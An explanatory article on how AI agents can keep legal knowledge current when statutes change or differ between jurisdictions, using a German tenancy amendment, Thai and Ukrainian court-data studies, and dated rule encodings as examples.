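# Keeping AI legal compliance current when the law changes and differs between jurisdictions

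## How law changes and where an AI system keeps it

Legislatures amend statutes, courts change how they interpret them, and conduct that is legal in one jurisdiction may be an offence in another. People and companies keep up by following the news, paying a lawyer or waiting for the authorities to contact them. An AI system that is meant to obey the law has a different problem, because much of its information about the law was fixed at an earlier date. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a large body of text that its developer collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. If a legislature changes a rule a week later, the model will keep giving the old one unless something else corrects it.

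An AI agent that gets the law wrong can do more damage than a chatbot, which only misinforms someone. The agent uses a computer to carry out tasks for a person or organisation, its principal. It answers letters, pays invoices and files forms. If it relies on a stale rule, meaning a copy of a legal rule that no longer matches the law, it can issue a wrongful refusal or make an unlawful payment before a person checks it.

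Law varies by place as well as over time. A jurisdiction is a territory together with the authorities whose law holds there. Germany is one, California is another, and a flat in Munich lies within several at once, since Bavarian, German and European Union law all apply to it. It is far from obvious which jurisdictions should count for an AI system. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists as candidates the place where the system operates, the location of its servers, the home of its developer, deployer or user, and the location of the people its actions affect. It leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

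### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, published by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025, is the fullest statement of the proposal that AI agents should themselves obey the law, instead of leaving that to their owners. They argue that agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They define a law-following AI as an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Its opposite is the "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves the principal and the risk looks worth taking. They think the case is strongest for agents that do government work, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

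O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, summarize the reasons for AI systems to follow the law rather than a code of ethics. Democratic bodies made the law, so it has a better claim to bind an AI system than the moral views of the company that built it. People mostly agree on where to find the law, it tends to be more precise than moral advice, and courts can settle what is unclear. These reasons apply to the law as it now stands. Once parliament has repealed a rule, an agent that keeps enforcing it in new cases can no longer appeal to democratic backing.

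In their Fordham paper, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's group expected future AI agents to find the applicable law, track changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. Earlier scholars had mostly imagined programmers translating a few fixed rules into code, an approach the group rejected. The group gave priority to criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs). They did not ask for perfect obedience to every law and were open to letting an agent run some legal risk. They left it largely to others to work out how an agent should keep track of changes.

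### A tenant's email

The running example is a small German rule. A residential tenant who receives a valid notice of termination can object that moving out would be a particular hardship and demand that the tenancy continue. Section 574b of the German Civil Code sets the form of that objection. Until the end of 2024 it had to be in writing, which in German law ordinarily means a document with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 text form has been enough, meaning a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, such as an email. The amendment only replaced the word *schriftlich* ("in writing") with *in Textform* ("in text form"). Haufe, a German legal publisher, describes it as a loosening of the requirement.

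Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to read the mail and draft replies. The landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, and the tenant objects by email on 20 February. These dates come from a question used to test language models in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). An agent working from the old rule would file the email as formally invalid and draft a letter telling the tenant so. The tenant is in the right, but may believe the letter and prepare to move out.

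The same outdated rule would do almost no harm in an agent working for the tenant. That agent would insist on sending a signed letter, which is still valid, and the tenant would only have to pay for a stamp. Whether an outdated rule is the cautious option therefore depends on whom the agent works for.

The reform did not change section 568 of the Code, which requires the termination itself to be in writing. An agent that had summarized the reform as "tenancy letters can now go by email" would be right about the tenant's objection but would wrongly conclude that the landlord could email the next termination.

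In O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's terms, this is a niche rule, unlike the law on murder or the constitution. It is a good example because its old and new versions differ by one word, the change has an exact date, and each version gives a definite answer.

### The ways law changes

The word swap in section 574b was part of a much larger reform, the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), or Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, which fills 35 pages of the Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's federal law gazette. Its 74 articles include examples of most of the ways a legislature can change the law.

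Enactment adds a rule, though the new rule may change little in practice. The Act added a paragraph to the Civil Code entitling tenants to see the receipts behind the landlord's statement of costs, but lawyers already derived that right from a general provision elsewhere in the Code, as the tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund (2025) points out. By contrast, changing one word in section 574b reversed the outcome of a dispute.

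An amendment changes the wording of a rule that remains in force, as with section 574b. Some amendments have no practical effect. The same Act corrects the spelling of the German word for bills of lading in the Commercial Code, and software that raised an alarm at every change of wording would treat that correction the same way as the change affecting the tenant's email.

Repeal removes a rule, as when the Act abolished an East German ordinance of March 1990 on craft cooperatives that had stayed in force for more than three decades after reunification.

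A rule can also expire on a set date without anyone acting on that day. Under the Act, the board of a cooperative may decide to accept members' declarations in text form even where the cooperative's statutes require writing, but only until 31 December 2029. A system that monitors the gazette for new legislation will find no announcement when that date passes, so it must have recorded the date years earlier.

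Courts also change the law, often without changing its text. A court may interpret a statute or constitution in a new way, or it may overrule one of its earlier decisions, which means declaring that the decision no longer states the law. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, its 1992 abortion decision, though the text of the Constitution had not changed. American courts can also annul law by refusing to apply statutes that violate the federal Constitution and by setting aside unlawful acts of government agencies. The text of an annulled statute may remain in print, so even an accurate copy can mislead readers about the current law.

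### The dates of a rule

A change in the law can have several dates, and the change to section 574b has at least five. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the Act on 26 September 2024, according to the firm Sonntag & Partner. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, consented on 18 October, as the accounting firm EY (2024) reported. The president signed the Act on 23 October, the gazette published it on 29 October, and the change took effect on 1 January 2025, the first day of the next quarter.

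For two months, the new wording was public and certain to take effect but was not yet the law. An agent that searched the web in December 2024 would have found many articles saying that an email is enough, but that answer was wrong for an email that arrived the same week. A system can apply a new rule too early as well as too late. Knowing the law in force, the version of a rule that is legally valid on a given date, protects against both errors.

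Different parts of a single Act may take effect on different dates. According to its final article, this one takes effect on eleven different days. A clause on the digital pension overview applies from 1 January 2024, ten months before publication. This is a retroactive change, meaning one that alters the legal effect of acts done before it was made. The last clause takes effect on 1 January 2030.

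Which cases a new rule covers depends on the governing date, meaning the date of the event that decides which version of the law applies, and not just on the date the rule enters into force. Legislatures often set the governing date with a transitional rule, which sorts cases between the old law and the new. Some transitional rules in the Bundesgesetzblatt are intricate. Since 1 January 2025, long commercial leases no longer need written form, but leases that already existed on that day stay under the old version until 1 January 2026, or until the parties agree a change to the lease, if that happens sooner. An agent therefore needs the history of the lease as well as the statute and the date. New rules on shareholders' meetings took effect on 1 November 2024 but apply only to meetings that a company calls from 1 February 2025. Accounting vouchers must now be kept for eight years instead of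 ten, but the change took effect a year later for banks, insurers and investment firms.

The Act has no transitional rule for the tenant's objection. Prior and colleagues apply the version of the law in force when the tenant objected. On that reading, an email sent in January 2025 is a valid objection even to a termination from November 2024.

### Where the law sits in an AI system

An AI agent seldom has one copy of a rule. Legal content can sit in at least five places, and different people control them.

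| Place | What it is | Who can change it | How soon a change takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets, and with them whatever the model remembers of the law | The developer, through further training or a new model | Weeks at best, often months |
| Developer's specification | A document of principles for the model's conduct, which developers call a constitution or model spec | The developer | The text at once; the model's behaviour mostly after more training |
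| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of each task | Usually the deployer, the business that runs the agent | Minutes |
| Filter | A separate program that blocks certain requests or outputs | Whoever runs it, developer or deployer | Minutes for a list of rules, longer for a filter that itself needs training |
| Retrieved text | Statutes and decisions that the agent fetches while it works | Whoever maintains the database or website | As soon as the maintainer updates it |

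Law stored in a model's weights is hard to update. Nobody can find section 574b in the weights and edit its wording, and the deployer usually has no access to them anyway. Models also had trouble recalling law that had not changed. O'Keefe and colleagues quote results from LegalBench, a 2023 set of legal reasoning tests, in which language models recalled the right rule 59.2% of the time, while GPT-4, then the leading model, applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time. Developers have since replaced those models and recall has surely improved, but better recall does not help with a rule that parliament passed after the training cutoff.

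Specifications go out of date much more slowly because they rarely contain specific legal rules. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude steered it away from illegal activity in general terms. Such instructions remain valid when the Civil Code is amended, but they are too general to help the landlord's agent with the email.

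The landlord's software supplier could fix the problem on New Year's Day with one line in the system prompt, provided that someone there has read about the change in the gazette. A filter also needs someone to notice the change and update it. Until then, a filter written in 2023 to stop the agent from accepting unsigned objections will block the right answer even from a model that has learned the new rule.

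Retrieving the text of statutes is the most direct way to get a change in the law to an AI agent. Prior and colleagues note that updating the collection of statutes is enough to keep such a system current, with no retraining. The agent is then only as up to date as its source, and official sources can also lag. In May 2024, the English translation of the Civil Code on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's free collection of federal law, included amendments only up to August 2021. A notice at the top referred readers to the German text for the current law. An English-speaking agent that fetched the page and skipped the notice would have relied on a government website for a version of the law nearly three years old.

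These copies can conflict. When the tenant's email arrives, the agent may have "in writing" in its weights, nothing on the point in its prompt, and "in text form" in the statute it has just fetched.

People disagree about which copy of the law an AI system should mainly rely on. Those who favour written constraints want people to state the legal limits explicitly, in code, a filter or a list of rules, and to revise them by hand when the law changes. Advocates of reason-based training want the model to learn why a rule exists as well as what it requires, so that it can act sensibly when the law changes in a way nobody has written down for it. Supporters of law look-up want the agent to fetch the text of the applicable law when it acts and to rely on that text over anything the model learned in training.

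## Legal change as a distribution shift

In machine learning, a distribution shift occurs when a system is used under conditions that differ from those it was built or trained for. A spam filter trained on emails from 2015 has this problem in 2026, as does an agent that learned German tenancy law before 2025. The problem can be stated more exactly for law than for spam.

### Facts, date and place

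Whether an act is lawful depends on what happened, when and where. Let L(x, t, p) be the legal answer for facts x, governing date t and place p. In the tenant's case, x is an objection by email and p is Germany. The answer then depends only on t, so it is "invalid" for an email of 20 December 2024 and "valid" for one of 20 February 2025.

The date t refers to the law that governs the case, not to the day someone asks about it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese court that decides a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021, but the older statute generally still governs, with exceptions such as when the newer provision fills a gap in the earlier law.

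The legal answer L(x, t, p) depends on the facts x, the date t and the place p. A rule in a prompt or in a model's weights, such as "the tenant must object in writing", depends only on the facts: r(x) = L(x, t₀, p₀). It comes from an author or a training text concerned with one date t₀ and one place p₀, but its wording includes neither.

The statement "The standard rate of French corporate tax is 25%" has been true since 2022 but was false in 2021. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) traces the rate through article 219 of the French tax code, which kept the same number as the rate fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% in 2022. On a profit of one million euros, the tax due at the 2018 rate is about 83,000 euros more than at the 2022 rate.

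### Concept shift and covariate shift

A stored rule fails in use when r(x) differs from L(x, t, p). If it fails because the same facts now call for a different answer, this is a concept shift. The amendment of section 574b is an example, because an emailed objection used to fail and now succeeds.

In a covariate shift, the cases or their wording change, but the right answer for given facts stays the same. Suppose tenants begin to object through a messaging app. The rule on text form has not changed, but an agent that has only seen letters and emails must now decide whether a chat message is a legible declaration on a durable medium. Giving the agent the current statute corrects for concept shift, where the right answer itself changes, but does little to help it classify the chat message. An agent that reasons well about chat messages will still go wrong if it starts from the old rule.

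One reform can change both the correct answer and how often a type of case comes up. Once German tenants learn that an email is enough, more of them will presumably send one, so cases where the old rule gives the wrong answer become more common just after the law changes.

Rewording a law is not by itself a concept shift. When Prior and colleagues looked for amendments to build questions on, they counted a change as substantive if it altered rights or obligations, requirements, deadlines, thresholds, percentages, amounts or jurisdictions. They did not count editorial edits.

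Courts can cause either kind of shift. *ChronosLex* (2024), a paper on software that classifies legal texts, separates the gradual drift of legal concepts from abrupt changes through landmark decisions, overrulings and legislation. An overruling, such as that of *Casey*, is a concept shift with no change in the text of the law. Most judgments apply a standing rule to facts that no court has yet ruled on, which is formally a covariate shift but can have the same practical effect as a concept shift. If an agent has been guessing that chat messages do not count as text form, and Germany's highest civil court holds that they do, the guess is as wrong as it would be if parliament had amended the Code.

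Moving to another jurisdiction changes p, which is a concept shift wherever the two laws differ. It usually changes x too, because forms, customs and legal vocabulary also differ.

Concept shift formally becomes covariate shift if the date and the place count among the inputs. L itself then never changes, and an amendment only means that the inputs include dates that were not in the training data. This does not help a model that relies only on its training, because nothing in German law up to 2023 implied that parliament would replace *schriftlich*. The value of L at a new date therefore has to come from outside the model. Kolt and colleagues propose something similar for place, with legal knowledge bases for each jurisdiction that people update regularly and that the AI system queries while it works.

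### Ukrainian judgments in peace and war

*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) measures how much worse legal prediction models perform on cases from a later period than the one they were trained on. It uses 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions, mostly from civil and commercial disputes, divided into three periods: peacetime (2008–2013), the years from the annexation of Crimea (2014–2021), and the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). Ovcharov trained four variants of XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that is tiny by current standards, to predict from the facts of a case whether the court granted the claim, dismissed it or granted it in part. Ovcharov trained each variant on one period, tested it on cases from all three, and measured performance with macro-F1, which scores each of the three outcomes separately and averages the scores.

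The larger general-purpose classifier, trained on peacetime cases, scored 68.2% on peacetime test cases and 41.0% on wartime ones, a loss of 27.2 points. The smaller one lost 20.3 points. Two variants first trained on a large body of legal text lost only 11 to 12 points, but their peacetime scores were much lower.

The general-purpose models trained on wartime cases did no worse on peacetime cases than on wartime ones. The smaller model scored 69.3% on peacetime cases and 60.3% on wartime cases.

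That asymmetry looks more like a covariate shift than a change in the verdict given to the same facts. If changed verdicts were the main problem, one would expect performance to drop in both directions, because the mismatch between the two periods is the same either way. Martial law brought new time limits and new grounds for dismissing claims, which the older data do not contain, while wartime judgments still cite plenty of old law. Ovcharov calls legal language "additive" for this reason. But the experiment cannot confirm this explanation, since new rules and new kinds of cases arrived together, and the peacetime cases may just be easier.

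The study has other limitations as evidence about AI agents. Predicting how a court ruled differs from judging what is lawful. A simple method based on word counts beat all four classifiers by a wide margin, and that method had lost 27.9 points over time in Ovcharov's earlier work. Few countries go through a comparable upheaval.

Ovcharov's remedy was further training in chronological order, which raised the general-purpose models' wartime scores by 16.5 and 19.0 points without reducing their peacetime scores. Training in reverse order lowered their wartime scores by 12 to 14 points. In *ChronosLex*, however, chronological training helped on only three of six datasets, and on others it made the models fit recent data too closely.

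Ovcharov also tested whether a classifier trained in one country would work in another. A classifier trained on Swiss judgments scored between 33% and 36% on Ukrainian ones, with two possible outcomes. A program that gave the same verdict in every case would score about 33% on an evenly divided set, so next to nothing the Swiss classifier had learned carried over. It scored only 49.4% on Swiss cases, so the result is weak evidence about how far the two countries' laws differ.

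### The Thai audit

Isolating concept shift requires keeping the facts fixed and changing only the law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) did this for Thailand, after first checking how much the law changes. For 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts, it compared each cited section as it stood on the day of the decision with the same section on 1 September 2026.

| Court | Decisions | Cited law since amended | Cited law since repealed |
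|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court (since 1935) | 51,566 | 56.1% | 11.0% |
| Constitutional Court (since 1998) | 2,025 | 2.7% | 59.8% |
| Administrative Courts (since 2001) | 101,315 | 26.2% | 16.4% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases (since 2016) | 1,744 | 19.3% | 3.9% |

Overall, 50.7% of the decisions cite law that has since changed. This is only partly because some cases are old. Half the cases from the 2010s cite a section that was rewritten within five years. The Constitutional Court stands out because Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and again in 2017. Of the 1,031 Acts the Thai parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amend or repeal an earlier one.

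These percentages overstate how often any single provision changes, because a decision is counted if even one section it cites has changed. Of the cases the team then turned into test questions, 71% contain at least one changed citation, but 65% of the individual citations still match today's text.

### Swapping the text

The test questions come from 1,670 of these cases. In a typical one, a woman died with no spouse, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section did not name siblings as heirs. A later amendment put them next in line. A language model given the 2014 text reached the same result as the court, but it awarded the sister the money when given the current text.

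Akarajaradwong and colleagues repeated this swap across the whole set with 13 open-weight models. Each model received the facts, the questions, the date of the decision and the full text of the sections that the court had relied on. One condition used the sections as they stood on the date of the decision, and the other used the current version. Three larger language models then graded each answer from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use, which caps an answer with the wrong verdict at 4 points. The answer's score was the median of the three grades.

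When the law had not changed, scores in the two conditions differed by 0.01 points, as expected. When a section had been amended, using the current text lowered scores by 0.25 points on average. When a section had been repealed, leaving nothing in current law to cite, scores fell by 0.79 points.

In 428 of the amended cases, the amendment had changed the rule that decided the question, and the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points. In the other 331, only the wording had changed, and the drop was zero, with a margin of 0.03 points either way.

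The size of an edit was a poor guide to which group it fell in. The team measured it by cutting both texts into overlapping three-character sequences and taking the share of sequences that the two do not have in common:

d(a, b) = 1 − |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

Here T(a) is the set of sequences in the old text and T(b) the set in the new one. Changes of wording barely lowered performance, regardless of their size, but changes of the rule lowered it by 0.21 points even when the edit was smaller than average. In the Bankruptcy Act, parliament replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", and some buyers lost their protection. In the Civil and Commercial Code, a 2025 text divides marital property equally between "each spouse" instead of naming the man and the woman, and a case about two plots of land comes out the same. The German change from *schriftlich* to *in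 Textform* is, like the bankruptcy example, a small edit that changed the rule.

A loss of 0.45 points out of 10 is modest, given that providing the models with any legal text at all, current or not, raised their scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Most of the loss was in the reasoning rather than the verdict. When the models had the text then in force instead of today's, their agreement with the court rose from 57.6% to 59.2% on amended law and from 53.9% to 58.4% on repealed law. These figures matter most for an agent that acts on its verdicts. If amendments that only changed the wording contributed nothing to the gain on amended law, the gain where the rule itself changed would be nearly three percentage points. The effects are probably small partly because the cases are hard and rest on several sections, so a single outdated section seldom decides the result, whereas the tenant's email is a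 much simpler case that turns on one word.

Better models may lose more from the swap. Among the 13, the stronger ones generally lost more, up to 1.35 points on repealed law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues think this is because stronger models base their answers more closely on the text they are given. The best of the 13 scored 5.75 with the right text. Leading commercial models score up to 7.78 on part of the same benchmark with a search tool, but the team did not run the swap on them.

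The paper is inconsistent about who sorted the amendments. The body of the paper describes manual labelling, but a table caption attributes the sorting to "the judge", the paper's term for the grading models. The experiment also applied new law to old cases, whereas a deployed agent with an outdated rule applies old law to new ones. Either way, the text of the law doesn't match the governing date, so the finding should carry over, though nobody has shown that the harm is equal.

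### What legal benchmarks measure

Developers usually test a model's legal accuracy with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, 10 give the date of every item, and 9 record which version of the statute an answer relies on. They found none that grades a model on which version it uses.

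That last claim holds for older benchmarks such as LegalBench, but it is too sweeping for the newest entries on their list. Huang and colleagues count a provision as correct only if the model also picks the version that governs the case. Cymbler and colleagues accept only the figure that applied on the date in question, and they also check whether a search found the right version. Both papers appeared in August 2026.

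The usual scoring misses this kind of error. On the Thai cases where the rule had changed, models given the current text of the law still cited the right section numbers, and their citation score fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark that checks only section numbers would have missed most of the errors.

Benchmarks also go out of date. NitiBench, an earlier benchmark from the same team, has 3,729 questions on the Civil and Commercial Code as it stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer match the law, including the citation to the section on the minimum age for marriage.

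### How fast a list of rules goes stale

That 2.3% makes it possible to put numbers on the complaint that a written list of rules "goes stale". Suppose a rule changes λ times a year on average. Each change opens a window of length D, in years, between the day the new rule takes effect and the day someone corrects the copy. If the system uses the rule N times a year, it uses the outdated version about N × D times in each window. So:

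wrong uses per year ≈ λ × D × N

The approximation is good when λD is small. More exactly, if each correction updates the copy to the version in force at that time, the copy is out of date for a fraction λD / (1 + λD) of the time.

Suppose a company gives its agent 500 written constraints, each restating one legal provision, and nobody revises them. If the provisions change at the pace of the Thai civil code, 2.3% of the constraints, or 11 or 12, would be outdated after two years. That is about 1.16% a year, and after five years the expected number is 500 × (1 − 0.977^2.5), or about 28.

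Some of those entries will be harmless because only the wording changed. In the Thai swap, the rule itself changed in 428 of 759 amended cases, or 56%. Applying that share reduces the numbers to six or seven after two years and 16 after five. The 56% is a rough estimate here, since it comes from court cases whose sections changed over decades. The true share for 2024 to 2026 could well be lower, because Thailand's marriage equality law rewrote phrases such as "the man and the woman", often without changing the outcome.

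The calculation assumes a constant rate, which the Thai data give some reason to doubt. At 1.16% a year, a quarter of the sections would have changed after about 25 years. The oldest parts of the code date from the 1920s, yet only 25% of the sections cited in NitiBench have ever been amended. Either amendments were unusually frequent in these two years, or they keep changing the same few sections. Either way, 28 is too high for a civil code.

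That rate is far too low for tax law. Cymbler and colleagues collected 21,040 versions of the 3,696 articles in the main French tax code, or 4.7 changes per article. Spread over the 93 years the collection covers, that is 5% a year, and the actual rate is higher because most articles are much younger than that. At 5%, a list of 500 tax constraints would have 49 outdated entries after two years and 113 after five, without discounting changes that only affect wording. The changes are also very unevenly spread here, with 94 versions of the article on tax-exempt income alone.

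Whether entries change independently of one another affects the spread of the count but not its expected value. If changes were independent, the five-year count at the Thai rate would nearly always lie between 18 and 38. The real spread is likely wider, because legislation often changes many rules at once. Germany's Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act altered dozens of laws, and China's Civil Code replaced several major statutes. A list of Chinese contract rules could have been almost fully current in December 2020 and mostly out of date a month later.

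### Why the delay can matter more than the rate

Suppose the agent applies each of its 500 rules 100 times a year, which makes 50,000 uses. The formula then gives these numbers of uses of an outdated text per year:

| Time until someone corrects the copy | Thai civil code (1.16% a year) | French tax code (5% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2 | 7 |
| Three months | 145 | 625 |
| Two years | 1,160 | 5,000 |

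(The shortcut overstates the last figure, which is nearer 4,500 on the exact formula.)

Moving from the slowly changing civil code to the faster-changing tax code multiplies the errors by about four, while lengthening the update delay from a day to two years multiplies them by 730. An agent with two-year-old civil law therefore makes well over a hundred times as many errors as one whose tax rules someone corrects daily. A software company can't control how often parliament amends the tax code, but it can decide who reads the gazette and how soon changes reach the agent. Delays may also be longest for the laws that change least often, since accountants check the tax rates every January and few people reread the law of leases.

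An outdated rule can still give the right result. A tenant who objects by signed letter succeeds under both versions of section 574b. Strictly, N should therefore cover only cases in which the old and new versions give different results, such as objections by email.

A correction should also preserve the old rule, because an agent handling a dispute from 2024 still needs the law of 2024. In the Thai experiment, missing repealed law lowered the models' scores three times as much as having the wrong version of an amended section. When the models had to search for the law themselves, replacing an index of current law with an index of the law in force on the decision date raised scores by 0.47 points on repealed law and 0.11 points on amended law, but models that rarely searched did not improve.

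With a statute, the delay can be zero if the gazette publishes the new text before it takes effect, as it did with section 574b. A supplier can then enter the new rule in advance, with its starting date. An overruling usually comes without notice, so the delay is at least the time it takes someone to read the judgment.

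## The case for written constraints that people revise

People who favour written constraints think that an AI agent's legal limits should be explicit, dated and testable, and that someone accountable should make every change to them. When an agent rejects a tenant's email, for example, the landlord may want to know why. If the agent relied on a written constraint, someone can look up the rule, the period it covers, the section of the Code behind it and the name of the person who approved it. Nobody can look these up if the agent relied on what its model learned about German law in training.

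The simplest written constraint is a line in a system prompt, such as "tenants may object by email". A language model still has to interpret that line, and may interpret it differently next week. A conventional program returns the same answer for the same facts every time. Kolt and colleagues list the level of assurance, from probabilistic specifications to formal guarantees, among the choices developers face. A program can guarantee only that the system applied the rule as written to the facts as recorded.

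### The British Nationality Act as a program

The idea is much older than language models. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the 1981 Act, which defines who is a British citizen, into a form of logic that the programming language Prolog can run. A Prolog program consists of facts and of rules with the form

A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ

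where A is a conclusion and each B is a condition. Under section 1(1) of the Act, a child born in the UK once the Act is in force becomes a citizen if either parent is a citizen or has settled there. The corresponding rule has conditions for the place of birth, the date of birth, the date on which the Act took effect and the parent's status on the day of the birth. Asked whether Peter is a citizen, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each condition from other rules, from stored facts or by asking the user. It can also explain how it reached its answer.

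The Act uses phrases such as "good character" that it does not define. The team left these for people to judge, so the program could give a conditional answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

Sergot and colleagues did not claim to have automated legal reasoning, and nobody meant to put their experimental program into service. They chose this Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and, in 1983, courts had not yet interpreted it, advantages that few statutes share.

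An agent can use such a program as a check before it acts. Suppose the landlord's agent drafts a letter rejecting an objection. A language model picks out the facts the rule depends on, such as what kind of document arrived and when. The program applies the rule to those facts and releases the letter, blocks it or passes it to a person. The language model can still misread the email, but it no longer decides which form the law requires.

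### Code that mirrors the statute

Sergot's team kept the program close to the wording and structure of the Act, partly to make it easier to maintain when the law changed. *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) recommended this as a basic principle for legal software. Isomorphism means a well-defined correspondence between the rules in the program and the passages of the source text. If each section of the statute has its own piece of code, a programmer can handle an amendment to one section by editing only that piece, and a lawyer can check the code and the statute side by side.

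Section 550 of the Civil Code, for example, provides that a lease for more than a year runs for an indefinite period unless the parties conclude it in writing. The Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act left that section unchanged but amended section 578, which extends rules on residential leases to land and business premises, so that text form is now enough for those leases. In code that mirrors the statute, only the rule for section 578 changes, by gaining an exception. A programmer who had condensed both sections into "leases of more than a year need a signature" would have to notice that the line covers two kinds of lease and that the law has changed for only one of them.

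*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language in which each legal paragraph has its own translation into code. The language handles exceptions roughly as statutes do. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it determines the result. If none applies, the general rule does, provided its own condition holds. If two apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error, so the programmer learns of a conflict in the encoding or the law itself. The language's developers used it to express complex sections of the US Internal Revenue Code and the calculation of French family benefits. Both are mostly arithmetic with many exceptions, so they suit this method better than most law does.

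Isomorphism doesn't always keep an edit small. Section 47 of the British Nationality Act lets a child become legitimate when the parents later marry, which can change who counts as the father. Sergot's team had written rules about whether one person is the parent of another. To handle section 47, they had to add a date to that relationship and change every rule that mentioned parents. If parliament had added section 47 later, that one section would have required edits throughout the program. Even a short provision can also be encoded faithfully in several ways, which can differ in which party has to prove what.

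### Section 574b as a dated rule

Here is the rule on the tenant's objection, in structured English instead of a programming language. The 2025 amendment requires adding the lines marked with a plus sign.

```
  Rule 574b(1)1, version 1
    an objection has a valid form if it is in written form
    covers objections declared from 1 September 2001
+   covers objections declared until 31 December 2024
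+ Rule 574b(1)1, version 2
+   an objection has a valid form if it is in text form
+   covers objections declared from 1 January 2025
+   source: Federal Law Gazette 2024 I no. 323, article 14 no. 6
+   next review: 1 July 2025
```

The edit adds six lines and deletes none, so the agent can still handle a dispute about an objection from 2023. The supplier could have saved it on 30 October 2024, the day after the gazette published the Act, and version 1 would have kept working until 31 December.

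"Text form" refers to a separate rule for section 126b, which defines the term for the whole Code. A signed letter meets that definition too, so nobody needs to add a line to keep signed letters valid. The rule for section 568, on the landlord's termination, does not change. A developer can confirm all this by running a few test cases through both versions:

| Document | 20 December 2024 | 20 February 2025 |
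|---|---|---|
| Tenant objects by email | Invalid form | Valid form |
| Tenant objects by signed letter | Valid form | Valid form |
| Landlord terminates by email | Invalid form | Invalid form |

Interpreting the words "objections declared" requires a legal judgement. This version follows the reading of Prior and colleagues, who go by the date of the tenant's objection. A lawyer who disagrees can find the phrase and change it. Writing the rule down also shows that the amendment does not settle whether an email sent just before midnight on 31 December counts on the day the tenant sent it or the day the landlord received it. Sergot's team found a similar gap in the British Act, which does not specify when a person becomes a citizen. They had to assume that it is the moment of birth or, for abandoned babies, the day someone finds them.

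Section 574b needs only one start date, but some rules need more. LegalRuleML, a standard format for exchanging legal rules between computers, has three kinds of date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) lists them as in-force, efficacy and application times. Roughly, these are the periods when the rule belongs to the legal system, when it can have effects, and when the events it applies to take place. Software with a single start date would either apply the new German rules on shareholders' meetings three months too early or misreport when they became law. Logicians have also modelled annulment, which can undo a rule's past effects as well as its future ones.

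### Rules that expire without notice

A program that applies a legal rule will keep running without error after parliament replaces the rule. This is a long-standing complaint about writing law as code. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) observed that amendments and repeals come at unpredictable intervals, and that the resulting maintenance problems had limited the practical use of such systems.

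The usual reply is to give each rule an expiry date, such as the review date in the example above. If the program drops a rule when that date passes, whatever the rule prohibited becomes permitted, which is worse than keeping a slightly outdated prohibition. When a rule expires, the agent should instead stop acting on it without human review and send each case under that rule to a person until someone renews the rule.

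Regular reviews take a lot of work for what they find. A company with 500 rules that reviews each one every six months does 1,000 reviews a year. If its rules change as often as the Thai civil code, about six of those reviews will find a change. A reviewer who finds nothing 170 times in a row will probably stop reading carefully. The company will still learn of changes three months late on average, because a change falls on average halfway between two reviews.

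A review trigger works better. The supplier monitors the gazette and flags a rule whenever an amendment names the section that rule came from. This is easy if the code mirrors the statute, since each rule already records its section. It can cut the delay to a few days. Regular reviews then serve as a backstop for changes the trigger will miss, such as an overruling.

A trigger that fails to fire can also mislead whoever checks the agent's work. Shah and colleagues tested this with technical standards for the internet, where a newer document often replaces an older one. They asked four language models to review answers that cited replaced standards. The models saw the title, date and summary of both documents. In some runs they also saw a line from an amendment record. The team had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The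 table shows how many of these 24 errors each model caught.

| Model | Texts only | Texts plus the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

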